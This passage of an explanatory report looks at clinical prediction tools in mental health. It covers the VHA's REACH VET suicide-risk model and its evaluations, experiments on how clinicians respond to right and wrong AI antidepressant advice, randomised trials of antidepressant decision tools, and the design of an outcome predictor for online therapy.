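Researchers disagree about what to conclude from such numbers. The science news service Scimex (2025) reports that Spittal and colleagues, whose review found similarly low values, concluded that such algorithms are not accurate enough for screening or for choosing who gets an intervention. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, had already argued that such critics apply the wrong standard. Fazel has a stake in the matter as the lead developer of OxSATS, a calculator that estimates the risk of suicide after self-harm from 11 items.

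They also argue that a model can report a probability, as heart-disease calculators do, instead of sorting people into "high risk" and "low risk". The clinician and patient can then decide what to do about it. PPV measures performance at one threshold, and the right threshold depends on what happens to the people above it. They would judge a model first by its AUC and by its calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risks. If a model gives 1,000 people a 2% risk each, about 20 of them should turn out to be cases.

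This fits OxSATS better than REACH VET. VHA's software ranks the patients at each centre and selects the top 0.1%, rather than everyone whose risk exceeds a set probability, so doubling every patient's estimated risk would produce the same list. Poor calibration would matter if clinicians quoted the probability to veterans or used it to choose treatment.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel also recommend judging usefulness by net benefit, a measure that sets true cases found against false alarms:

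net benefit = [true positives − false positives × p/(1 − p)] / number of patients

The value p is the risk at which acting becomes worthwhile. If a clinic is willing to make up to 100 phone calls to reach one person who is about to attempt suicide, p is 1%, and each false alarm counts against the list as 1/99 of a true case. For attempts or deaths, the REACH VET list finds 325 true cases, which far outweigh its 5,951 false alarms, equivalent to 60 true cases. If only deaths count, it finds 3.4 true cases, far fewer than the 63 needed to offset the false alarms.

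The formula also shows that PPV is more relevant than its critics suggest. For a list that already exists, net benefit is positive exactly when PPV is greater than p. PPV should therefore be judged against the burden of acting on a false alarm, which p reflects, rather than against 100% or the PPV expected of a blood test. Counting deaths alone, the monthly list has a positive net benefit only if VHA would be willing to make about 1,850 calls to reach one person who would otherwise die within 30 days.

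Seyedsalehi and Fazel cite one economic estimate of how many is too many. In a study of American primary care, a safety plan (a patient's written list of steps to take in a crisis) and follow-up calls were good value once PPV reached 0.07% for deaths or 0.8% for attempts. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, needed a PPV of 0.2% for deaths or 1.7% for attempts. The REACH VET formula's PPV for deaths within a month is just below 0.07%, but its PPV for attempts and deaths combined is well above all these thresholds. The comparison is rough because the study assumed a test that would flag around 5% of patients, and a longer window would raise the formula's PPV for deaths.

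The reply therefore shows that a PPV of 5%, or even 0.05%, is not by itself a reason to dismiss a model. It doesn't show that a flagged veteran benefits from the call, as Seyedsalehi and Fazel accept. They say that a prediction model is useful only when linked to an effective intervention, and that randomised trials would give the best evidence. They knew of no such trial for any suicide prediction model.

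### What staff do with the list

Each medical centre has a REACH VET coordinator, who opens the month's list of veterans on an internal dashboard. The coordinator has about a week to find the right clinician for each newly listed veteran, notify that clinician and record the notification. Veterans already in mental health care are assigned to the clinician who provides it. Others are usually assigned to a primary care doctor or a member of the mental health staff.

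The clinician then has another week. They first check the veteran's record for gaps in care, such as a missed appointment that nobody followed up or a specialist service that might help. They then contact the veteran, explain the raised statistical risk, discuss what further care might be useful and document the conversation. *The Veterans Health Administration REACH VET Program* explains that VHA recommends particular treatments but doesn't require any, because it had little evidence about what works for people identified only by a statistical model.

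Clinicians have no script for the call. Matthew Miller, the VA's head of suicide prevention, told Government Executive that a clinician might begin, "you've been identified as being at elevated risk for suicide", then offer help and ask for the veteran's views. The veteran learns the result but not the reasons for it. A readable formula could supply reasons, such as taking a statin or having frequent appointments last spring, but giving these to a veteran as reasons would be strange and probably misleading.

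Staff took some time to carry out these steps reliably. McCarthy gives the figures:

| | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician re-evaluated care | 46% | 88% | 99% |
| Clinician attempted outreach | 43% | 86% | 99% |
| Attempts that reached the veteran | 74% | 71% | 89% |

REACH VET is decision support, but it gives the clinician only partial control. She can decide that a veteran's care needs no change, but she can't remove a name from the list, and the rules require her to review the record and contact the veteran the first time the name appears. The veteran can decline whatever she offers. The programme doesn't prompt a review of the other 99.9% of patients, so clinicians using it can correct its false alarms but not its misses. To find the patients it misses, VHA relies on other safeguards, including screening questions and a "high risk" flag that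 staff add to the record themselves.

GAO found that 76% of the 98,814 veterans on REACH VET lists from 2017 to 2021 had no earlier high-risk flag from staff. Yet officials at all seven centres GAO interviewed said they already knew most of the people listed. Both can be true, because staff may know a patient well without thinking of them as suicidal. One official said the programme was most useful for people such as newly diagnosed cancer patients, who are in and out of hospital but have no contact with mental health services.

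Many veterans reappear on the lists month after month. Of 351,234 entries in that period, 72% were repeats, and more than 1,400 veterans appeared over 20 times. Clinicians may decide whether a repeat needs another call. This discretion is sensible given the workload of staff, some of whom complained to Government Executive of large caseloads and small teams. But it also gives clinicians some room to discount a name that has appeared many times, and so to trust the model too little, which is the opposite risk to automation bias.

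### Whether the programme prevents suicide

Measuring the programme's effect is hard because veterans are added to the list when they are doing badly. Recent attempts and hospital stays raise the score, and many people would have fewer of both in the following months whatever VHA did. A simple before-and-after comparison would count that decline as an effect of the programme.

McCarthy and colleagues dealt with this by comparing differences three times over. They looked at the change from the six months before flagging to the six months after it. They subtracted the same change among patients whose scores fell just below the cut-off. Then they repeated the whole calculation for 2014 and 2015, when there was no programme, by working out whom the formula would have flagged, and subtracted that as well. For the share of patients with a documented suicide attempt, the sums in percentage points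 were

- with the programme: (−10) − (−4) = −6
- before the programme: (−7) − (−3) = −4
- difference: (−6) − (−4) = −2

After adjustment for age and sex, the reduction was 5 points. The study covered 173,313 people and also found slightly more completed outpatient appointments, fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits, and more new safety plans.

The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. The effect more than doubled after adjustment for two variables, so it is sensitive to the choice of statistical model, and the flagged and comparison groups were already following somewhat different trends before flagging. The results count only the suicide attempts that staff recorded. The evaluators work mainly for the department that runs the programme, although they published an unfavourable result along with the good ones. They detected no effect on deaths from suicide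 or any other cause.

That first analysis followed deaths for only six months. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, extended it to two years and 266,246 observations, and again found no detectable effect. After 12 months, the estimated suicide rate was 1.25 times what it would have been without the programme, and after 24 months it was 0.92 times. Both estimates are compatible with no change. The uncertainty interval for the 24-month estimate runs from 0.68 to 1.24, so the effect could be anything from a cut of about a third to a rise of about a quarter. Dent and colleagues calculate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over a year.

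They suggest that the programme may affect attempts and deaths differently because different people are involved. Those who die tend to be older, are more often men and use more lethal methods, and a phone call about missed appointments may do less for them. The short list also limits how many deaths the programme can prevent. If outreach prevented every suicide among flagged veterans in the month after flagging, it would prevent three or four of 179. VHA could flag more people, but flagging 5% would mean more than 300,000 names a month, and Kessler and colleagues found that their best method would still miss 72% of suicides.

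Neither mortality study supports public claims that REACH VET saves lives. David Shulkin, who led the VA when the programme began, told Government Executive that research had shown it was doing so. The evidence in the programme's favour is fewer documented suicide attempts and better contact with care, which are worth having even if the death rate doesn't fall.

### Version 2.0

VHA replaced the formula in June 2025. It was overdue for an update, since its weights dated from 2017 and were based on deaths between 2009 and 2011. In 2024 The Fuller Project, a newsroom that covers women, also reported that the algorithm treated being a white man as a stronger sign of risk than factors that mainly or only affect women. The new version adds military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, and leaves out race and ethnicity.

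Version 2.0 is also a different kind of model, an ensemble that combines the predictions of several models. It has 650 predictors, some of which describe the area where a veteran lives. VHA's researchers described it in *BMJ Mental Health* in 2026. A summary of that paper, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients with elevated suicide*, says that they trained it on more than seven million veterans observed between 2016 and 2019. The summary also reports that version 2.0 identifies more cases, concentrates risk more strongly in the top group and performs equitably across demographic groups, but it gives no figures for these gains.

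Even a large gain would be hard to attribute to the model's complexity. The new version uses a more flexible method, but it also has more recent data and ten times as many predictors, which an ordinary penalised regression could have used too.

In the 2017 formula, anyone could look up the weight given to a past suicide attempt or a patient's race. A large ensemble generally has no single weight for each predictor, because a predictor's effect depends on many others and passes through several models before it reaches the score. Clinicians may hardly notice the change, as their part of the programme never required them to read the weights. Outsiders lose the most. Journalists could object to the race variable because they could see it in the formula, and Harris and colleagues could rebuild seven-year-old scores from a list of coefficients and some database scripts.

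The model leaves out race, but its predictions could still track race, as in Rudin's reoffending example, because it uses 650 predictors, including data on neighbourhoods. No one could rule this out by reading the model, so someone has to test its results group by group.

Such a test can also give surprising results. Dimambro, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients*, matched veterans who had died by suicide with living patients who had the same risk percentile under the old formula. Black veterans were 5.4% of those who died and 11.7% of those who lived. These shares should have been about equal if the formula was equally accurate for everyone, so it seems to have overstated Black veterans' risk relative to others', even though race was among its variables. Women were 4.2% of those who died and 7.7% of those who lived, which suggests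 that the formula didn't underrate their risk of death either, though this comparison doesn't cover suicide attempts. The sample includes only patients with recent clinical notes, which may distort both comparisons.

### Whether a simpler model would have done as well

Several studies have directly compared simple and complex models of suicide risk, with mixed but fairly consistent results. The simplest model, in *Predictive Modeling of Suicidal Ideation in US Veterans* (2026), adds up a person's answers to the PHQ-2, a questionnaire with one question about low mood and one about loss of interest. The researchers used this score to predict suicidal thoughts in a national survey of veterans and compared it with five other methods, from logistic regression to a neural network.

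| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Two-question score | 0.80 |
| 9 variables available in clinics | 0.78 to 0.83 |
| 32 variables | 0.85 to 0.88 |

The researchers call the improvement statistically significant but clinically modest. This slightly understates the gain from the fullest models, which would correctly rank 50 to 80 more of every 1,000 pairs. The gain came mostly from the additional information. With the same 32 variables, the best and worst methods differed by only 0.03, and some models with nine variables did worse than the two questions.

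This result doesn't transfer easily to REACH VET. The study predicted self-reported suicidal thoughts, and most veterans who die by suicide have denied having such thoughts when asked. *Clinical Guide*, a digest of the study for clinicians, adds that the accuracy may be inflated because the same people supplied the data both times.

The army studies are closer to VHA's problem because they predict attempts and deaths from records. For attempts within six months of a health assessment, *Predicting suicide attempts among US Army soldiers using information available* reports an AUC of 0.79 for a simple lasso. The quarter of soldiers whom it rated most at risk made 69.5% of the attempts. In *Predicting suicides among US Army soldiers after leaving active service* (2024), a lasso nearly matched an ensemble, and the lasso's predicted risks mostly agreed better with what happened. Complex models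 can also lose accuracy on patients from outside the training data, as deep learning and random forests did in *A proof-of-concept machine learning model for short-term suicide risk stratification*, a study of depressed young people. In the same study, an ensemble of two simpler methods raised the AUC only from 0.82 or 0.83 to 0.84. But the study was small and flexible methods need a lot of data, so its results may not apply to VHA, which has seven million patients.

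The best argument for a complex model is that it can use information a short formula can't. Dimambro and colleagues fed the text of clinical notes into a model built from decision trees, and it improved on the old REACH VET score, chiefly for veterans at low or moderate risk, the group in which most suicides occur. One version used 516 measures of psychological and social themes that experts had defined in advance. Another used counts of up to 27,000 words and phrases, which are harder to interpret than the themes, but it was generally more accurate.

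For version 2.0, VHA could measure what the ensemble adds by fitting a penalised regression to the same 650 predictors and the same years, and publishing both results. Rudin's weaker proposal would require something similar of companies that sell black boxes. If the regression came as close to the ensemble as it did in the army, VHA could get most of the gain from a formula that outsiders can check. If the ensemble found many more of the veterans who go on to die by suicide, few people would give that up for readable weights, at least while a high score leads only to a review of the veteran's care and a phone call.

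## An experiment on AI advice about antidepressants: what explanations did to clinicians

REACH VET gives staff a patient's name and a list of actions to take. Software that recommends a drug leaves more to the clinician, and its benefit depends on how well they judge when to follow the advice and when to ignore it. Antidepressants are an obvious use for such advice because doctors can choose from about two dozen, and guidelines offer little help in picking one for a given patient. *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of 42% to 53%, so about half of patients have to try something else.

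In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested how clinicians respond to this kind of advice. They recruited 220 American prescribers online, nearly nine in ten of them psychiatrists. Each participant read 17 short patient descriptions and chose an antidepressant for each. The descriptions covered five invented patients, whose names and ages changed when they reappeared. Every patient had already taken one common antidepressant without success and had a medical condition that made certain drugs less suitable.

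Five of the 17 descriptions came without advice. Each of the other 12 came with a list of five drugs, with the recommended one at the top, and scores for how likely the patient was to stay on that drug. Participants believed that machine-learning models had produced the recommendations, but the researchers had written them so that eight were right and four were wrong. For a patient with heart disease linked to high blood pressure, for example, the wrong advice was venlafaxine, which guidelines discourage in such cases. The researchers attributed each recommendation to a different model so that participants could not judge any one model's reliability.

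Each recommendation appeared with one of four explanations:

- no explanation
- a placebo, which said only that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes
- a feature-based explanation, which listed four items in the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction
- a heuristic-based explanation, which gave prescribing rules written by two experts, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia

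The experiment measured accuracy as agreement with experts. For each patient, five specialists in psychiatric drugs rated 24 antidepressants as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1), and the most common rating became the drug's score for that patient. Nobody took the drugs, so the scores don't measure which choices would have worked.

### Why good advice did not help

Clinicians scored 0.357 on average without advice and 0.356 with it. A clinician who always accepted the top recommendation would have scored 0.667, nearly twice the average.

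The overall figure hides two opposite effects. Clinicians scored 0.384 when the advice was right and 0.299 when it was wrong. Two recommendations in three were right, which gives

(2 × 0.384 + 0.299) / 3 = 0.356

Right advice raised the score by 0.027 and wrong advice lowered it by 0.058, so one wrong recommendation cancelled out about two right ones. If q is the share of recommendations that are right, clinicians break even when

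q × 0.384 + (1 − q) × 0.299 = 0.357

This gives a q of about 68%, almost exactly the accuracy of the simulated advice. The figure is rough because the gain from correct advice was not statistically significant. If the true gain was zero, no level of accuracy would be high enough. The calculation also assumes that clinicians would treat more reliable advice in the same way, but in a real clinic they might learn to trust it.

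Based on the same numbers, the accuracy threshold for leaving the clinician out is much lower. On this scoring, clinicians who saw the advice would do better than the advice alone only if the advice was right less than about 33% of the time.

Clinicians lost far more by ignoring correct advice than by relying on wrong advice, although Jacobs and colleagues emphasise the danger of the latter. Anyone who chose a correct top recommendation scored 1, so an average of 0.384 means that clinicians chose it at most 38% of the time. It is harder to say whether they were wrong to ignore it. The five experts all worked in the north-eastern United States, and a score of 0.357 from a group of mostly psychiatrists may partly reflect disagreement among specialists about antidepressants.

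Participants seemed not to notice when advice had misled them. On a five-point scale, their average confidence was 3.67 without advice, 3.65 with right advice and 3.62 with wrong advice, differences that could be due to chance. They rated wrong advice only slightly less helpful than right advice (3.40 against 3.52). Clinicians who called themselves "extremely familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, against 34% for those who were not familiar with it. Clinicians with greater familiarity were also less accurate and more confident, yet they rated the advice as more useful. A hospital that surveyed its staff about such a tool could therefore get enthusiastic answers from people who rarely follow its advice.

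### What the explanations changed

The table gives the average score for each type of explanation. The last column combines the scores for right and wrong advice in the experiment's two-to-one ratio. Without advice, the score was 0.357.

| Explanation | Right advice | Wrong advice | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 | 0.362 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 | 0.342 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 | 0.352 |
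| Heuristic-based | 0.390 | 0.327 | 0.369 |

When the advice was right, the type of explanation made no detectable difference. When it was wrong, clinicians who saw a feature-based explanation scored 0.262, significantly lower than they scored without any advice, but not significantly lower than the 0.298 they scored when wrong advice came with no explanation. The experiment therefore shows that explanations did not protect clinicians from wrong advice. It doesn't establish that feature-based explanations made the harm worse, although the average score was lower with them.

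Heuristic-based explanations might plausibly help clinicians notice wrong advice better than lists of features do. A list of features shows which facts influenced the model, but not whether those facts are good reasons to prescribe the drug. If the model wrongly recommends venlafaxine and its explanation lists the patient's heart disease, it appears to have taken the disease into account. A prescribing rule that heart disease counts against venlafaxine would expose the mistake. Clinicians who received wrong advice scored highest with heuristic-based explanations, but the difference between 0.327 and 0.262 could be due to chance.

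### What primary care clinicians asked for

Most patients with depression see a primary care clinician rather than a psychiatrist. For a companion study, *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*, Jacobs, He and colleagues (2021) interviewed 14 primary care clinicians at an academic medical centre. Ten discussed an early prototype of an antidepressant tool, and eight, including four of those ten, tried a revised version.

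The early prototype used a chart to show which features had influenced each prediction. Clinicians found it of little use. One said the features "just feel a little random" and doubted they would change his or her practice. An American primary care appointment lasts about 20 minutes, and the clinicians said they couldn't spend part of it deciding whether to trust a prediction. They wanted to decide once whether to trust the model, based on randomised trials, the view of a major medical society or the experience of colleagues. The researchers replaced the chart with a link to information about how they had validated the model.

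Clinicians did want explanations when the tool's output surprised them. The revised prototype predicted that an apparently ordinary middle-aged patient was likely to stop treatment, and it rated nortriptyline, an older drug the clinicians seldom prescribed for depression, as a favourable option. Most clinicians rejected advice that conflicted with what they knew, although some said it would make them think again about the patient. Jacobs and colleagues therefore recommend explanations that appear only on request and compare the advice with treatment guidelines. For example, a clinician might read that another drug comes first in the guideline, but that the tool rated nortriptyline higher because the patient also has migraines.

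This design would probably have caught the venlafaxine error, since the recommendation went against published guidelines. It would help less with choices between drugs that the guidelines treat as equally good, where doctors most need help. It could also lead clinicians to reject every recommendation that departs from the guidelines, in which case the tool would add nothing to them. The interviews can't show whether the new design would reduce errors, because the researchers did not measure this.

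Deciding once whether to trust a tool is similar to London's recommendation to rely on tools that have passed careful tests. It saves time, but a clinician who has stopped questioning a tool is less likely to notice when it is wrong about one patient. Jacobs and colleagues accept that developers would have to work out in advance where the tool is likely to err, and perhaps not show its advice in those cases.

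### Whether people and AI usually do better together

Two reviews of research on people working with AI suggest that the antidepressant experiment is typical in one way and unusual in another. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same team, did the same for generative AI, covering 420 papers from many fields. Both reviews measure differences in performance in units of standard deviation, which describes how widely individual results are spread. A negative number means that people with AI did worse than the comparison.

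| People with AI, compared with | 2024 review | 2026 review | Antidepressant experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 | about 0 |
| the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 | −0.75 |

In both reviews, AI improved people's performance, but people using AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. The clinicians in the antidepressant experiment also did worse than the advice but, unusually, the advice didn't help them at all. Other groups usually gain something from an AI that outperforms them, so the result is weak evidence that AI advice in general is useless to clinicians.

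The 2024 review also found that when people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations on average, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. In one set of experiments in the review, people recognised birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. For spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

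Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 review. In the 2026 review, people gained more from AI that provided explanations, but this is not evidence that explanations help them outperform the AI alone. The comparison was exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. AI agents also did nearly all the paper searching and data extraction, with only small checks by the researchers. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a four-item list of features has the same effect as an explanation written by a modern language model.

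The experiment with deliberately biased AI described earlier, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023, separates the effects of good and bad models more clearly. Participants judged whether hospital patients with breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they were right about 73% of the time without AI. Healthcare Dive reports that an ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with image-based explanations. Without explanations, the biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, about four times as much as the ordinary model raised it. Explanations recovered only 2.3 of those points. Jabbour explains this failure by saying that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it reveals about the model.

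None of these averages shows how many errors the AI caused. For language models, the closest estimate comes from Cusacovich and colleagues, who found that doctors' agreement with wrong suggestions was 17 points higher when they could see the suggestions than when they couldn't. This estimate is very uncertain because the study included only 13 doctors.

### Trials with real patients

A tool could improve patients' outcomes even if clinicians are bad at judging its advice, for instance by prompting them to follow guidelines or to ask what the patient wants. Two randomised trials have reported better outcomes with software for antidepressant treatment, but neither shows that the AI's predictions caused the improvement.

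The first trial tested a system from Aifred Health, a company in Montreal. The system shows doctors their patients' questionnaire results, takes them through a treatment guideline step by step, and uses a neural network to estimate the chance of remission (near-complete recovery) with each of ten drugs or combinations. Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*, randomised 47 clinicians to use the system or to receive only the questionnaire results and training in the guideline. Of the patients they analysed, 12 of 42 (29%) reached remission with the system and none of 19 did without it.

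The difference was statistically significant, but two recoveries in the comparison group would have made it non-significant. The investigators would have expected about 10% of that group to recover, and at that rate a group of 19 would have no recoveries about 14% of the time by chance. The trial also stopped early because money ran out. Clinicians with the system recruited far more patients, which may mean they were more motivated. Many of the investigators worked for Aifred or owned shares in it.

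The trial provides even less evidence about the AI component. Clinicians opened its predictions at 67% of first visits and 7% of second visits, and hardly ever after that. The drop was mostly by design, since the network could only advise on the initial choice of drug. Clinicians kept using the guideline module, which they opened at 68% to 80% of the next three visits. Guideline-based treatment programmes with no AI have also done better than usual care in most randomised trials, so the guideline module could account for much of the benefit.

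The second trial was larger. It tested PETRUSHKA, a web tool that Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025) describe in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*. The tool predicts how severe a patient's symptoms will be after eight weeks on each drug:

predicted severity with drug X = predicted severity with fluoxetine + expected difference between X and fluoxetine

The prediction for fluoxetine comes from the records of 187,757 patients in English primary care, and the difference between drugs comes from 130 randomised trials with about 40,000 participants. Using trials to compare the drugs avoids a version of the asthma problem. Doctors have reasons for giving different drugs to different patients, so a comparison based only on ordinary records could reflect differences between the patients rather than effects of the drugs.

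PETRUSHKA then ranks the drugs by expected benefit, the chance that the patient will stop taking them, and side effects, giving each equal weight. Patients say which side effects would bother them most and discuss the list with their clinician. The tool takes three minutes to use, according to the University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026).

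The trial randomised 540 patients in Brazil, Canada and the UK to the PETRUSHKA tool or usual care. After eight weeks, 17% of the PETRUSHKA group had stopped taking their antidepressant, compared with 27% of the usual-care group. After 24 weeks, the PETRUSHKA group's depression scores were about two points lower than the usual-care group's on a 27-point scale, but about half of the scores were missing by then. Patients and doctors also knew who had used the tool, which may have influenced the results.

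Andrea Cipriani, who led the trial, accepts that it can't separate the effect of the predictions from the effect of asking patients what they want. He told ConsultantLive that his team is designing a double-blind study to separate the two. If the benefit comes from the conversation, a printed table of side effects might work nearly as well, which would remove the need to explain a neural network's predictions.

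There is also some reason to doubt the prediction models themselves. A review by He and colleagues found 19 studies of models that predicted results for two or more antidepressants, and only seven had tested a model on outside data. Many of the models may identify patients who will recover on any drug, which doesn't help clinicians choose between drugs. Aifred's was the only one that ranked drugs for individual patients within a single model, and its AUC was 0.65. That figure can't be compared directly with the 68% break-even point, but it is too low to assume that clinicians would gain from following the rankings. Aifred's model also produces reports listing the five features behind each prediction. In the Jacobs experiment, clinicians given wrong advice did worst when it came with similar explanations.

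### Asking for the clinician's judgement first

Having clinicians record their own choice before they see the software's can reduce automation bias. They can then compare the advice with their own choice, and the operator gets a record of how often the advice changes a decision, for better or worse. A chest X-ray study, *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, used this order. Doctors first said whether they saw a collapsed lung, then looked at the AI's markings and said whether they would order a further scan.

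Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, used the same order for antidepressants. They asked 22 physicians to choose a drug for each of three invented patients and then showed them simulated chances of remission, weight gain, sexual problems and fatigue. Each physician used three versions of the tool. One only displayed the probabilities. The other two also combined them into a score for each drug:

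score = Σ (weight of outcome × value of outcome) / Σ weights

In one of these versions, three senior psychiatrists had set the weights. In the other, the physician set them with sliders.

The weights given to outcomes can matter as much as the predictions. Emma, an invented patient, has a 46% chance of remission with sertraline and 39% with bupropion, but her risk of sexual problems is 25% with sertraline and only 5% with bupropion. If we count only these two outcomes and ignore the tool's rescaling of the values, remission needs nearly three times as much weight as avoiding sexual problems for sertraline to rank higher. The right ratio depends on what Emma wants, so a model can't work it out from trial data.

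| Version | Usefulness (out of 5) | Average time | Changed first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | 3.27 | 405 seconds | 26% |
| Weights set by experts | 3.41 | 321 seconds | 16% |
| Weights set by the physician | 4.18 | 356 seconds | 33% |

Physicians clearly preferred to set the weights themselves. One objected that weighing outcomes is "precisely the clinical work that psychiatrists should be doing". However, a primary care physician liked the experts' version because "it felt like magic". The differences in time were not statistically significant.

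The study provides more evidence of this design's drawbacks than of its benefits. Even the fastest version took over five minutes, a quarter of a typical American primary care appointment, although physicians might get quicker with practice. Participants also failed to record a first choice in 15% of cases, and busy clinicians might skip the step more often or enter whatever comes to mind. The researchers, some of whom have ties to Aifred, did not measure whether the changed choices were better. They also did not include a group that saw the advice straight away, so the study can't show whether judging first reduces automation bias. Judging first might even make clinicians cling to their first choice, which would be harmful if they already ignore most good advice, as in the Jacobs experiment.

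Another option is to divide the decision between the clinician and the software, with each handling a different part. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 review had assigned separate parts in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. In the 2026 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the work was associated with better results, relative both to people alone and to whichever of people or AI did better alone, although this comparison was also exploratory. For antidepressants, the software could estimate the benefits and side effects of each drug, the patient could say which side effects matter most, and the clinician could check for anything the model had no data on, such as a planned pregnancy or a previous bad reaction. PETRUSHKA already works partly this way.

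## Predicting who improves in online therapy: how one design team weighed the choices

The antidepressant tools in the previous section ranked or recommended drugs. A team from Microsoft Research and SilverCloud Health, an online therapy provider, chose to build a tool that gives clinicians much less information. It estimates whether a patient is likely to improve, and leaves the clinician to work out why and what to do about it. *Designing Human-Centered AI for Mental Health* (Thieme, Hanratty and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail how the team arrived at this design and which harms it hoped to prevent.

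SilverCloud's patients, most of whom have mild to moderate depression or anxiety, work through lessons and exercises in cognitive behavioural therapy on their own. Every week or two, a supporter, typically a psychology graduate with some further training, spends 10 to 15 minutes reviewing a patient's progress and writes a personal message. Many supporters are trainees or novices, because people often take the job as a step towards another one.

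### Choosing what to predict

The team began by interviewing 15 supporters at a National Health Service (NHS) trust in Berkshire, England. Supporters first look for signs of suicide risk. Then they check whether the patient's scores are falling on two questionnaires, the PHQ-9 for depression (0 to 27 points) and the GAD-7 for anxiety (0 to 21). If the scores have stalled, they look for an obstacle such as poor sleep, and they may discuss the case with a supervisor.

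The interviews suggested many uses for AI, from detecting risk in patients' messages to helping novices write replies. The team also built a model that suggested which lesson a patient should do next. The team settled on predicting outcomes because only just over half of patients respond to treatment for depression and anxiety (Prasad, Chien and colleagues, 2023, *Deep learning for the prediction of clinical outcomes in internet-delivered CBT*). A supporter who learns early that a patient is not improving as expected can still make changes. To protect privacy, the team removed patients' free text and demographic details before analysing the data, which also narrowed the options.

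The team chose to predict "reliable improvement", a fall of at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 on the GAD-7, which is more than measurement error would explain. NHS services already use this standard to judge their success. The team trained one model for each questionnaire on the records of 46,313 patients. Both are recurrent neural networks, which read the patient's scores so far in order and update a running summary at each step. The networks are black boxes, but they outperformed logistic regression and the other methods the team tried. After three questionnaires, their predictions were correct about 88% of the time for depression and 87% for anxiety.

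### Which error to avoid

A positive result here means the model predicts that the patient will improve. A patient with a false positive won't improve and may miss out on extra help. A patient with a false negative will improve, but the supporter may spend extra time on her or move her to a more intensive treatment that she doesn't need. Clinicians thought false positives were worse, since a negative prediction would mostly make them work harder. The team therefore set specificity at 95% and accepted a sensitivity of 66% for depression and 70% for anxiety.

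These figures also reveal how many patients improved. If p is the share who did,

accuracy = sensitivity × p + specificity × (1 − p)

For depression, 0.878 = 0.661p + 0.95(1 − p), so p is about 25%. Of 1,000 such patients:

| | Improved | Did not improve |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted improvement | 165 | 38 |
| Model predicted no improvement | 85 | 712 |

Predicting that nobody would improve would be right 75% of the time, so 88% is less impressive than it sounds. Despite the high specificity, nearly one in five predictions of improvement is wrong, compared with about one in nine predictions of no improvement, because patients who don't improve are three times as common. A supporter who has only heard that the tool is "87% accurate" would probably not guess this.

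The threshold also makes discouraging predictions more common, and the supporters were already worried about how these would affect their morale.

### What the screen shows and leaves out

The team then showed five mock-ups to 13 supporters, seven of whom had taken part in the interviews. One was a dial with a needle that pointed to a red "NO" or a green "YES". The others were a table of several outcomes, a small bar with an arrow and a text label, a comparison with similar patients, and a dashboard of predictions for everyone in the supporter's care. One supporter felt that the red "NO" on the dial "screams failure". Supporters liked the small bar best.

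The final version has a row of five boxes for each questionnaire, shaded from grey to green, with a label from "very unlikely" to "very likely". It appears on the patient's page, near the scores the model used. The table lists the main choices.

| Choice | Fear behind it | What the team gave up |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction before the third questionnaire | Wrong predictions | A warning in the first weeks, when many patients drop out |
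| No prediction if the patient's scores start below the clinical cut-off | Misleading bad news about people who are nearly well | Predictions for the mildest cases |
| Grey and green boxes, with no red | Demoralised supporters | A more striking warning |
| Percentages only in a drop-down menu | Too much attention to small differences | Precision at a glance |
| Predictions only on individual patients' pages | Competition between supporters and less focus on the individual | An overview for supervisors, and a comparison that helped some supporters understand the prediction |
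| No reasons and no recommended action | Over-reliance and loss of professional judgement | Help in deciding what to change |

The last choice, to leave out treatment advice and reasons, gave up the most. One supporter objected that a percentage "doesn't tell me what I need to do". Thieme and colleagues accept that more specific output could be more useful, but point out that even professionals disagree about the best treatment for a given patient, so specific advice would be wrong more often and could do more harm. They also thought that reasons would take up review time and lead supporters to read too much into the result, and they wanted supporters, especially novices, to keep making their own assessments.

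Withholding the reasons for a prediction may not prevent over-reliance, though. One supporter feared that busy colleagues would want a machine to "give me the answer", and another would usually trust an accurate prediction over their own intuition. Supporters can still treat a prediction without reasons as the answer, and a novice has little to check it against except the scores beside it. The team therefore relied heavily on training.

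Most of the supporters worried that negative predictions could be demoralising. Some said that a negative prediction would push them to try harder, but one imagined seeing it after three sessions and thinking, "What's the point?" A wrong prediction could then come true because the supporter gave up. Softer colours may make negative predictions less discouraging, but they don't change how many patients receive one.

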